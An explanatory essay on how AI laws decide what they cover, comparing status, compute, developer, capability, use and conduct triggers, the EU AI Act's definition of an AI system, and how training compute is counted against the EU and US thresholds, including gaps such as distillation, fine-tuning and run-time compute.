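# Should AI rules attach to what a system is or what it does?

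## How a rule decides what it covers

Every AI rule, whether written by a government, a regulator or a company, needs a way to determine which cases it covers. A rule might cover any software that counts as AI, only models that took more than a certain amount of computation to build, only companies above a certain size, or only employers who let a machine sort job applications. According to *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, and almost 150 became law. The bills dealt with subjects as different as faked videos, biased decision systems and AI that slips out of human control. The press called all of them "AI legislation", though two laws with that label may cover entirely different systems.

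### Trigger and duty

A rule of this sort has a trigger, which is the fact that makes it apply, and duties, which are what it then requires. Road law uses several kinds of trigger. A bridge's weight limit depends on the vehicle. Licence classes depend on the driver, so a person with an ordinary car licence may not drive a forty-tonne lorry on the road, however well they would drive it. A speed limit depends on conduct, whoever is driving. School-zone rules depend on the setting, so driving the same car at the same speed can be legal on the ring road and illegal outside a school.

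Deciding when a rule applies (its trigger) is separate from deciding what it requires (its duty). A town may choose streets near a school, in term time, at the start and end of the day as its trigger, but it still has to decide whether drivers there must slow down or stay out. A law's trigger can be too wide or its duties too strict, and each problem needs a different fix.

*Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares nine frameworks for frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the highest capability of their time. By June 2026, the frameworks had largely converged on the same duties, which were to write and publish a safety plan and to assess and reduce risks. But their coverage still differed in which firms in the supply chain they bound, how large a model had to be, which risks counted and how severe a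 harm had to be.

A rule's trigger and its duties can concern different things. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a possible statute whose trigger is a model and whose duties fall on the whole company. A developer that had trained a single model above a set size would have to answer for its internal governance and its defences against sabotage by its own staff, including in work unrelated to that model.

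Most triggers also pair a thing with an act, because a thing on its own has nobody responsible for it. For example, the EU's AI Act applies when somebody brings an AI system to market, supplies it to others or puts it into use, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026).

### Six kinds of trigger

The simplest rule to state is one that covers anything that counts as AI. Curl and Rozenshtein mention a California law of this kind, which requires developers of generative AI (software that produces text, images or sound) to make digital watermarking possible. Such a rule is harder to apply, and Casey and Lemley (2020) think in *You Might Be a Robot* that nobody has yet offered a decent definition of AI.

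Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a compute threshold by requiring developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

Some rules depend instead on the company's revenue, headcount or research budget. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that would cover any developer spending more than $1 billion a year on research and development of general-purpose AI.

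A capability trigger depends on what a system can do, as determined by tests or someone's judgment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned, gives the example of setting a threshold on tests of how well models find software vulnerabilities, to identify those that might help with cyberattacks.

Use triggers depend on what a system is used for or where it is used. For example, Illinois has a law against discriminatory AI in hiring, but the law doesn't cover the same model when it is used to draft a lunch menu.

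Last, a rule can cover conduct, meaning an act or a harm, whoever or whatever is responsible. Laws against fraud and negligence are old examples. A newer one is the 2016 US law against ticket scalpers who use software to buy up seats. Insurance Journal's *How Laws Will Tell Humans From Robots Is No Joke* (2019) explains that Congress restricted efforts to get around the checks ticketing websites use to keep bots out, instead of trying to define a "scalper bot".

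Rules on AI status, training compute and the developer are all status-based, because they depend on what a thing is or where it came from. Rules on capability, use and conduct depend on what a system "does", but that word is loose enough to cause trouble. For example, a voice-imitation program may have the capability to copy a stranger's voice from a short recording. A bank may use the program to read balances aloud to blind customers. Someone else may phone the bank in a customer's voice and empty the account, which is conduct. A legislature worried about that theft could regulate the capability, the use or the conduct, with very different effects on the bank.

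The word "entity" is even more confusing. Ball and Ramakrishnan use it for companies, so by entity-based regulation they mean regulating large AI developers. In *Beyond Tools and Persons*, Ning and Ding (2026) use it for the robot or AI agent itself. They complain that the EU's AI Act focuses on what a system does, by which they mostly mean its intended use, and neglects what it is. A call for entity-based rules may therefore be a call to look at corporate accounts or to ask how deeply a care robot has entered a patient's life. "Status-based" is the safer name for the wide idea and "developer-based" for the narrow one.

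Laws seldom rely on a single criterion to decide what they cover. In *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, Schuett (2019) groups the possible criteria by how a system is made, what it is used for and what it can do, and finds that none of them works alone. For example, a rule based only on the ability to move objects would cover both industrial robots and vending machines, which carry very different risks. Schuett proposes combining criteria, as in a rule for facial recognition systems that police use and that were trained on labelled examples.

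A rule that joins its criteria with "or" covers more systems than one that joins the same criteria with "and". *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024) describes a California bill that tried both. An early draft covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or expected to perform as well as those models, which would have brought in cheap, capable new models. The final draft covered models that used more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train, which would have let models fall outside the rule as computing got cheaper.

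Several laws can also apply to a single product at once, each under its own conditions. Most AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with some independence) run as online services, and according to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), these will probably fall mainly under the EU's data-protection and online-platform laws. The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, may not apply to the same agent until its maker builds it into a device or a program that customers install.

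### Proxies and bad fits

Lawmakers usually care about harm, which is hard to measure before it happens, so they choose a proxy that is easy to measure. In two examples from the California report, US labour law exempts businesses with less than $500,000 in annual revenue from certain record-keeping, and the Federal Reserve more closely supervises American banks with $250 billion or more in assets. Most risks vary continuously, according to the report, and a threshold has to be set somewhere along the range, so neither figure marks a point where the danger suddenly appears.

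A rule is over-inclusive if it covers harmless cases and under-inclusive if it misses harmful ones. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, gives an example of an under-inclusive rule. A town bans noise above 100 decibels after ten at night, and a reveller plays his stereo at 99 decibels by an open window, six inches from a sleeping neighbour. The ban may even encourage him, since he knows exactly how loud he can legally be. A rule that makes every manufacturer fit a certain safety device is over-inclusive if the device is useless on some manufacturers' designs.

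Compute thresholds can miss dangerous models and cover harmless ones. As *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains, training compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. A small model built with better methods can be more capable than its compute suggests, and a large model may have no dangerous skills. Goodhart's law also applies, since a measure stops being a good one when people start aiming at it. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls the result the "governance misspecification problem", after the technical problem of telling an AI system precisely what one wants of it.

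How much a rule's bad fit matters depends on what the rule requires. Korobkin's example is a ban on leaving any rubbish in a park. The ban covers apple cores, which do no harm, but carrying one home is little trouble. By the same reasoning, covering too many models is acceptable if a rule only requires developers to notify a regulator, but not if it forbids release. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) would therefore use compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and would generally base the choice of safeguards on other evidence, such as tests of what the model can do.

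A rule's coverage should also depend on its aim. *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (Arnold and Bernardo, 2025), which comments on a draft of the California report, praises the draft for recognising that different policies need different criteria for inclusion. A rule against algorithmic discrimination concerns different systems and firms from a rule about frontier models, so no single definition of AI will serve both.

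### Bright lines and standards

Lawmakers also choose how much to settle beforehand. A speed limit of 65 miles an hour is a bright line (Korobkin's word is "rule") because one fact decides the case. A law telling people to drive "no faster than is reasonable" is a standard, so somebody has to weigh the weather, the traffic and the road. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when they get their content, which is before people act for a bright line and afterwards for a standard.

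Bright lines take more work to write than standards, because the drafter must think through the cases in advance, but less work to apply. Korobkin therefore favours bright lines where similar disputes keep coming up, and standards where disputes are rare or varied, or where the right answer changes quickly. If a safety device becomes cheaper every year, leaving it out may be reasonable one year and careless the next. A standard of reasonable precaution covers both years without amendment, while a bright line needs rewriting.

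A standard such as "drive at a reasonable speed" leaves people unsure what it allows. Cautious drivers go slower than safety requires, and confident ones tend to believe their own speed is reasonable. Judges can also blur the difference between rules and standards. When they excuse a speeding driver who has a sick friend in the back, they have started to turn a fixed speed limit into a standard.

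A bright line lets an AI company know where it stands before it spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training, while a standard can adapt to fast-changing technology. Biden's order used both. It broadly described the models it covered as those that perform well at tasks posing "a serious risk to security", and it set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations used in training until the Commerce Department could write something more exact.

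### Four tests

A trigger that fits the harm well can still be useless in practice. Four questions cover most of the ways this happens. They overlap substantially with Schuett's requirements for legal definitions and with Heim and Koessler's list of the merits of training compute.

Some rules make it easier than others for people to know in advance whether they are covered. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins but can generally observe capabilities only afterwards, which makes capabilities an awkward trigger for rules about the training itself.

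Some triggers for a rule are easier for outsiders to measure than others. Heim and Koessler point out that companies renting out computing power can confirm how much a customer used without revealing the customer's secrets. But what an employer asks a chatbot to do with CVs may leave no trace outside the firm.

People can easily evade some rules, as the reveller at 99 decibels did. Heim and Koessler think compute thresholds hold up fairly well against evasion, since a developer who uses less compute to stay under one will generally get a weaker and so less risky model. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that a company might split its spending among subsidiaries to stay below a budget threshold, but say courts and regulators have long had ways of treating such subsidiaries as one firm.

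Technical thresholds can go out of date. US export controls in the 1990s defined a supercomputer by its theoretical speed. Ordinary commercial machines soon caught up, the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly, and eventually the measure itself became obsolete. How easily a threshold can be updated depends largely on who has the power to change it. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds itself, while California's law on frontier models requires only a yearly reassessment. A US agency that wants to change its own regulation must normally publish a proposal and answer public comments, which can take several months to several years.

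### Models, uses, companies or conduct

In politics, the choice of trigger has become a dispute over what to regulate. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the company-based proposal, set out an early version in May 2024 in *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation*, a post in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. Ball distinguished rules for models, such as official approval of the most advanced ones; rules for each use, such as in classrooms, police departments or insurance companies; and rules for conduct, which prohibit fraud whatever tool is used. He preferred rules for conduct. That day, OpenAI had shown its GPT-4o model guessing a researcher's emotional state through a phone camera. The EU's AI Act forbids using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and schools, with medical and safety exceptions, but a manager may lawfully read an employee's face. Ball saw no obvious reason to treat the machine differently.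 One possible reason is that an AI system could monitor every employee all day, which a manager cannot do.

Ball was answering Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, who had argued that rules on use often end up broader than rules on the technology. Hammond replied that conduct rules would improve on the European approach but did not address the question, which was how to identify the leading laboratories for oversight. That seems right, because the two kinds of rule serve different purposes. A law against fraud mostly operates after somebody has committed fraud, while a regulator can use a compute threshold to decide whom to watch beforehand. By July 2025 Ball was arguing, with Ramakrishnan, that frontier AI rules should attach to large developers, though they did not exclude other kinds of rule.

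Others want more attention to context. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context Not Compute Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that the source of a model's training data, and how well that data matches the task, are better indicators of whether a system suits its purpose than the model's size.

Legislatures are passing AI laws before this debate is settled. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) counted three states with laws on frontier safety plans by August 2026, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had each published a blueprint for a federal law. ARI also reported that the Trump administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models on criteria it had not specified. A developer whose model is blocked this way cannot know, before building the next one, which fact about the new model would get it blocked too.

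## Rules that apply because something counts as AI

Some rules cover only AI, so whoever applies them must first decide whether a piece of software is AI. The rules don't cover software outside the definition, however much harm it does. In the EU's AI Act, many of the heaviest duties depend on what people use a system for, such as deciding who gets credit, but a credit program faces those duties only if it counts as an "AI system". But according to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), the vast majority of systems that meet the definition will face no requirements under the Act.

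### The EU's definition

Article 3(1) of the Act defines an AI system in one sentence, which the Commission's guidelines divide into seven elements. The Commission published the guidelines as a draft in February 2025 and adopted them that July. They aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

1. The system is machine-based. Anything that runs on a computer qualifies, and the Commission would include quantum computers and even biological systems that can compute.
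2. It works with some autonomy. Software that a person controls by hand at every step fails this test, but software that takes typed-in data and produces a result by itself passes.
3. It may adapt after release by continuing to learn. The word "may" makes this element optional.
4. It has objectives, whether its developer states them or they only show in its behaviour. An office assistant's objective might be to answer questions about a set of documents accurately, while its intended purpose is to help one department with its work.
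5. It "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs".
6. Its outputs are things like predictions, content, recommendations or decisions.
7. Those outputs can affect physical or virtual surroundings, for example by moving a robot arm.

Ordinary software has most of these features. A payroll program runs on a machine, calculates everyone's pay unaided, has an objective and changes what arrives in people's bank accounts. So whether a system counts as AI depends almost entirely on the fifth element, inference. The Act's preamble explains that inference includes the ability to derive a model or algorithm from data, and that the definition should exclude systems that only carry out rules people wrote.

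The Commission recognises two kinds of technique that give software this ability. In machine learning, software finds patterns in data. In logic- and knowledge-based methods, software reasons from facts and rules that experts have encoded, as early medical diagnosis programs did.

The guidelines exclude tools that speed up or approximate established mathematical methods, basic data processing such as database searches, programs that use classical rules of thumb, and very simple predictors. These exclusions cover a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores each position by a fixed formula, and a forecast that tomorrow will be as warm as last week's average. It's hard to find one principle behind them. The Commission treats long use of a method as a sign that it is only basic data processing, though a method's age is a poor guide to what it can do. The Commission also lists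 "search and optimisation methods" among the techniques that make software AI, which seems to describe the chess program.

### Three ways to rank the same borrowers

A lender with 500 loan applications and enough money for 200 could rank the applicants with a statistical scorecard, a spreadsheet or a language model.

An analyst builds the scorecard by fitting a logistic regression to several thousand old loans, each marked as repaid or defaulted. The regression gives each fact about a borrower, such as income or missed payments, the weight that best predicts default. For a new applicant with facts x₁, x₂ and so on, the scorecard computes z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …, where the b's are the weights, and estimates the chance of default as 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

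A lender could argue in good faith either that the scorecard is AI or that it isn't. It learned from labelled examples, and the Commission counts fraud detectors that learned from labelled transactions as AI. But the guidelines also name logistic regression in the passage on established mathematical methods that fall outside the definition. That passage could cover any regression, or only tools that make such methods faster. The narrower reading fits the Commission's reasoning better, because its examples are tools that make a calculation more efficient, whereas a scorecard's result determines who gets a loan. Still, the Commission also excludes any system whose performance a "basic statistical learning rule" could match, and the guidelines don't mention credit scoring.

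A loan officer builds a spreadsheet with rules from experience, such as 30 points for five years in the same job and minus 40 for a missed payment. This is almost certainly not AI, because a person wrote every rule and the Commission excludes ordinary spreadsheets by name. It is less certain if the officer adds dozens of rules that build on one another, because the file begins to resemble an expert system. The Commission counts expert systems as AI in one paragraph but refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems" in another.

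If the lender pastes each application into a language model and asks for a ranking, the system is easy to classify as AI. The Commission gives language models as an example of machine learning, and a recommendation about which candidate to hire as an example of an AI system's output.

Suppose the analyst copies the regression's weights into the officer's spreadsheet. Ranking applicants by z gives the same order as ranking them by their chance of default, so the spreadsheet now produces the same list as the scorecard. The Commission considers how a system was built as well as how it runs, so the spreadsheet might count as AI because a regression produced its weights. It would not count if the officer had chosen the same weights by judgment.

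An applicant who would have repaid loses the same loan whether a scorecard, a spreadsheet or a language model turns them down. A typed rule that deducts points for living in a poor district can discriminate as much as a fitted weight can, and nobody may ever have checked the officer's rules against actual repayments. The language model does add a risk, because it may react to spelling or a surname. With the scorecard or the spreadsheet, the lender can see which fact lowered the applicant's score. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) notes that one model can behave very differently on seemingly identical tasks, depending on how people prompt and adapt it. But the EU's uncertain boundary falls between the scorecard and the spreadsheet, which pose nearly the same risk to the applicant.

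### A US definition and its new name

The main US federal definition of AI, in 15 U.S.C. § 9401(3), is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. Under the definition, AI systems also take in information, turn it into models through automated analysis and use those models to suggest options. Unlike the EU's definition, it doesn't mention autonomy.

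The scorecard clearly meets this definition because a regression is an automated analysis that produces a model. The spreadsheet fits the first sentence because it recommends applicants for a goal the lender chose, and it would be excluded only if a court treated the second sentence as a requirement. The language model qualifies because its ranking is a recommendation, although this definition, unlike the EU's, doesn't list "content" among the outputs.

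On September 29, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". According to *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, agencies must use the new term in letters, websites and reports, while existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep their wording. The order defines Super Intelligence by reference to section 9401(3), so the new name covers the same systems as the old one. If a lender's scorecard was AI under federal law on September 28, it became Super Intelligence the next day, and the lender's legal duties stayed the same.

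Whether a rule applies depends on the definition a court would use, whatever the technology is called. In the industry, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond the best human minds, which does not describe any credit scorecard. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found both "superintelligence" and "artificial intelligence" on agencies' websites, and California's governor has ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence".

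Legal rules could still come to depend on the label. According to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026), the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. If Congress adopted a definition close to the industry's meaning, every federal law that relied on it would stop covering scorecards and most other current software.

### Being misled about what one is talking to

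Some rules apply because a system or its output counts as AI. Article 50 of the AI Act requires developers of systems that talk to people to make sure those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it's obvious. Developers of software that generates images, sound, video or text must mark its output so that machines can detect that it is artificial, and anyone who publishes a deepfake in the course of their work must generally disclose that it is artificial. A 2018 California law forbids using an undisclosed bot to deceive people online in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

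Status is a good trigger for these rules because the harm they address is mistaking an AI for a person. Suppose a widower exchanges messages every evening with a chatbot he believes is a woman in the next town. Every message may be kind and harmless, and a person might have written the same words. He has still been wronged, because he believes somebody is thinking of him. Neither testing the chatbot's capabilities nor checking its messages for false or dangerous content would detect this. The same reasoning supports the exception for obvious cases, where nobody is misled.

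What matters to the widower is whether a person is there, not whether the software meets the definition in Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act. A program that picks from a list of hand-written replies might fool him for a while, but it probably isn't an AI system under the Act. California's definition fits the harm better because it covers an automated online account when substantially all of its posts are made without a person, whatever technique produces them.

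The case for rules based on status is less clear for labels on synthetic media. A listener who cares whether a human sang a song needs to know whether AI made it, and copyright law has a similar interest in human authorship. But a fake video of a politician taking a bribe does harm by making people believe the bribe happened. A skilled editor could produce the same video without AI, and the EU's deepfake rule wouldn't cover it. The best defence of the rule is that AI lets anyone make thousands of such fakes cheaply. On that argument, the use of AI is a proxy for scale, and it will sometimes be a poor one. Labels also depend on the honesty of the people who apply them, and viewers may come to trust whatever has no label.

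### Task-specific and general-purpose systems

A single definition of AI also covers systems that have little in common. Wang and colleagues distinguish task-specific systems, which other writers call predictive, from general-purpose ones, often called generative. The scorecard is task-specific because its developer trained it to predict one outcome. A language model learns by predicting missing words in large amounts of text, and can do many jobs that nobody trained it for.

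Lawmakers who ignore the difference between predictive and generative AI write duties that don't fit the systems they cover. A New Mexico bill defines AI broadly enough to include systems that generate content, but would require disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender can list the factors in a scorecard, but nobody can list them for a model that learned from a large share of the internet. New York lawmakers made the reverse mistake. Their bill defined AI as anything that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, but its provisions on the theft of model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) were clearly meant for generative models.

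General-purpose models are also harder to test than scorecards. A lender can set aside a thousand old loans and compare the scorecard's predictions with what happened. A general-purpose model has no single task to check, and its marks on a multiple-choice exam are a poor guide to how well it ranks borrowers. Responsibility is also harder to trace. A scorecard's developer and the lender often work together and know what the system is for, while the developer of a language model can't foresee most of its uses. If another firm then fine-tunes the model (trains it further on its own examples), a court may struggle to work out whose contribution caused the harm. General-purpose models also raise legal questions that scorecards seldom do, such as those about defamation or help with making weapons.

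Wang and colleagues would generally attach rules to a system's applications and consequences rather than to the two categories. They would allow technical features as triggers only if a rule that ignores technology is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology itself, and the benefits outweigh the harms. For the lender, the loan decision would trigger the rules for all three methods, but each method would carry different duties. The lender could test the scorecard on old loans, but would have to test the language model with the prompts and settings its own staff use.

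EU law on genetically modified crops shows how people can avoid a rule that targets a technique. Wang and colleagues explain that the law targets crops altered with recombinant DNA, a technique for splicing genes. Seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations, to get crops with similar commercial traits that may be as risky or riskier.

### Technological neutrality

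The crop rules broke a drafting principle called technological neutrality, which the EU has long followed in telecommunications and data protection. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a paper for the think tank Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025) say the term covers three ideas. The law should treat technologies alike if they do the same job, its wording should still work when technology changes, and it should let customers decide which technology succeeds.

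In 2002, EU telecoms law defined a communications network by its function, conveying signals, and that definition covered many later technologies. But the law defined a communications service as one that mainly conveys signals over such networks, which excluded internet calling services such as Skype, even though customers used them like telephones. The unequal rules caused years of complaints until the EU changed the definition.

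Meyers and colleagues praise Article 3(1) of the AI Act for describing what a system does without specifying how. They consider the Commission's guidelines less neutral. For example, if logistic regression is exempt partly because it is old, a lender can take its scorecard outside the Act's scope by choosing an older method for the same job.

Meyers and colleagues mainly criticize how the EU AI Act treats general-purpose models. The Act's original drafters assumed that every AI system would have a particular purpose. ChatGPT, which appeared in November 2022 while lawmakers were still negotiating, did not. Lawmakers could have left responsibility with whichever firm sold the finished system, but firms building systems and firms building models blamed each other. The EU therefore created separate rules for models and used training compute to help identify them. Meyers and colleagues expect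 that measure to become less useful as smaller models become more capable. Amazon and Microsoft, which supported their project, have a commercial interest in how the EU regulates models, but Wang and colleagues make the same criticism.

Meyers and colleagues acknowledge that neutrality has drawbacks. General wording can be harder for small firms to apply and easier for others to game. They also point out that the AI Act singles out one technology simply by existing. A fully neutral law on lending wouldn't mention AI, and would cover a loan officer's spreadsheet as well as a language model. Companies building general-purpose models, however, asked the Commission for specific criteria to determine whether the Act applied to them.

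## Rules triggered by training compute

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model generally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations to train it and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A chess program trained with ten times as much compute doesn't count, because it can only play chess. Stricter duties start at 10²⁵ operations. A few weeks of extra training can push a model past that threshold, so how developers count operations can affect which duties apply.

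### Counting the operations

A language model trains on text cut into tokens, each a word or part of one. For every token, the computer makes a forward pass, in which the model uses its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to predict the next token. It then makes a backward pass to work out how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. A parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition on the forward pass, and the backward pass costs about twice as much. That makes six operations for each parameter and each token, so

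training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The formula works for large "dense" models, which use all their parameters on every token.

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10¹¹) on 15 trillion tokens (1.5 × 10¹³) takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 10% under the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. The developer then adds reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. If that stage uses another 20%, the total rises to 1.08 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

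A developer can also calculate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the seconds they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. In one of the European Commission's examples, training a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s running at half their top speed of 989 trillion operations a second, or about 6.5 × 10²³ operations in total. At the same rate, the 9 × 10²⁴ run would take about five million chip-hours, or three weeks on 10,000 chips. Anyone with the cloud bill could do this calculation without knowing how the model works.

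Neither method is exact, and the Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer who reports 9 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith might have used 1.17 × 10²⁵.

### The EU's presumption

The EU's trigger is formally a model's capabilities. Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing "systemic risk" if its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has such capabilities. The provider of a model with systemic risk (the company that puts it on the market) must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

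The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve computing power well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate their total training compute before the main training run starts. If the developer in the example had planned its reinforcement learning from the beginning, it would have had to notify the Commission before training began.

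The provider can try to rebut the presumption by showing, with test scores or forecasts of them, that its model is not among the most advanced. It can't argue that its safeguards make a highly capable model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of what the duties require. The duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so a provider with a model at 1.08 × 10²⁵ would have a reasonable chance if the leading models of the day had used ten times as much compute. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

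A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the change takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For the example model, that is 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. If the firm can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model that poses systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for one that doesn't. The Commission chose a fraction because training on the same extra data takes more compute when the model is larger. A firm that exceeds the threshold with a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the heavier duties for its own version.

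Few firms do that much fine-tuning today, as the Commission acknowledges. On its face, the test also counts each firm's compute separately, so three firms could each add 30% of the original compute, one after another, and nearly double the total without any of them becoming a provider.

### The American line

The 10²⁶ threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order was the first compute threshold in force anywhere. Developers above it had to report their training plans, their security and the results of red-team tests, in which experts try to get dangerous behaviour out of a model. The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, because specialised models need far less compute. As Pistillo and colleagues explain in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025), AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the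 shapes of proteins, took very little compute to train compared with a leading language model. They add that outsiders would struggle to check how much of a model's training data was biological. A developer might therefore avoid the lower threshold by mixing in enough ordinary text.

The order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, describe how a developer could have trained a model to just below 10²⁶ operations, then continued training it and called that fine-tuning. Counting all fine-tuning seemed impractical to them, because most of it uses less than 1% of the original training compute. By the end of 2024, Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos would count fine-tuning once it passed 15% of the original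 compute. Published experiments suggest that about 14.4% more compute cuts a model's error by 2%, roughly the smallest improvement that can be distinguished from noise.

President Trump revoked the order on taking office in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the detailed reporting rules it had proposed. At the end of 2024, no known model had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

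California's legislature had meanwhile passed SB 1047, whose final draft combined the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a $100 million cost test, meant to limit the law to rich companies. Developers would have calculated the cost from average cloud prices at the start of training. A fine-tuned version of a covered model would have counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million. But as Pistillo and Villalobos read the bill, fine-tuning would not have counted if the starting model was below the threshold. On that reading, a developer could have trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations, fine-tuned it with another 3 × 10²⁵ and stayed outside the law.

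Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he asked whether the law should look at the cost and number of computations or at "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors". A law can do both, using cost and computation to decide which systems to examine for risk. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

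### What is hard to count

The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all the compute that contributed to a model's capabilities. Nearly everything a laboratory does contributes somehow, so the Commission has had to specify further which compute counts.

Developers often train models on text that other models have written. If the text is private, the developer must count the compute used to write it, including the compute for text it discarded. A developer who generates 100 answers and trains on the best ten counts the compute for all 100. If the text is publicly available, none of that compute counts, because a developer may be unable to tell model-written text from other public text. Two developers could therefore train identical models on identical data and report different totals if one had posted its data online.

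The compute from a failed training run counts toward the total if researchers use the run's parameters as the starting point for another run, but not if they keep only what they learned from it.

Distillation is a bigger gap. It trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher", which makes the student far more capable than its own training compute would suggest. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that students can need as little as a tenth of the compute their teachers do. They worry that a company could train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student. Their proposed fixes include covering any student whose teacher was over the threshold, and lowering the threshold tenfold for distilled models, to 10²⁴ in the EU. Later that year, the Commission instead excluded the teacher's training compute from the student's total.

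There is a good case for the Commission's choice not to let a student model inherit its teacher's status. Six people built Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from GPT-4 and ChatGPT. If Orca had inherited its teachers' status, a team of that size could owe the same duties as OpenAI. But the rule also lets a developer avoid the threshold by keeping a large teacher unreleased and releasing only a smaller student. The main protection against this is the Commission's power to designate a student by name.

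The Commission's counting rules don't mention reinforcement learning. Compute that directly updates the model's parameters clearly counts. Before each update, the model has to generate many attempts at a problem, and developers may disagree about whether the compute for generating them counts. The attempts resemble private synthetic data, which counts even when the developer discards it, so the better reading is that they count too. Compute used to train a separate model that scores the attempts doesn't count. In the worked example, reinforcement learning took 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If half of those were used to generate attempts and the developer left them out, the total would drop to 9.9 × 10²⁴, below the threshold.

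Some models may continue learning after release. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the start of its main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and tells providers to keep tracking its total training compute. Suppose the example model skipped reinforcement learning, was released at 9 × 10²⁴ operations, and then trained on new data every month using 1% of its original training compute. It would cross 10²⁵ in the twelfth month. A provider could object that the Act's preamble counts only compute used "prior to deployment", and the Court of Justice has the final say on how to interpret the Act.

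A developer can also enlarge a trained model by adding parameters and training mostly those. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this takes 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch. The EU would also count the compute used to train the smaller model, because its parameters are inside the larger one, but the total would still be lower. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower threshold for enlarged models, at 5 × 10²⁴ operations in the EU or even 2 × 10²⁴.

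Several small models can also work together. Training ten models with 2 × 10²⁴ operations each takes 2 × 10²⁵ in total, yet none of them exceeds the threshold. The Commission adds up the compute when a developer merges the parameters of several models into one, but it has no such rule for separate models that pass messages to each other. Such a rule would be difficult to write because a firm can use a group of models from different companies and change the group from one task to the next.

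None of these laws count the compute used when people run a model. A model can use more compute at this stage by producing many answers and picking the best, or by working through a long chain of reasoning before it replies. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual compute on each request can match the effect of about 100 times more training compute. The gains continue further in mathematics and coding. They propose adding the equivalent training compute to the total, so that a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 1,000 times the usual compute would count as 10²⁶.

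Counting run-time compute toward the threshold would be hard to apply. The customer often decides how long a model works on a problem, so the same model could be below the threshold for one customer and above it for another. Regulators would also have to watch hundreds of smaller models. Heavy run-time compute makes every request expensive, which somewhat limits the loophole of running a smaller model for longer. The expense is least likely to deter someone with a single valuable target, such as a weakness in a bank's software.

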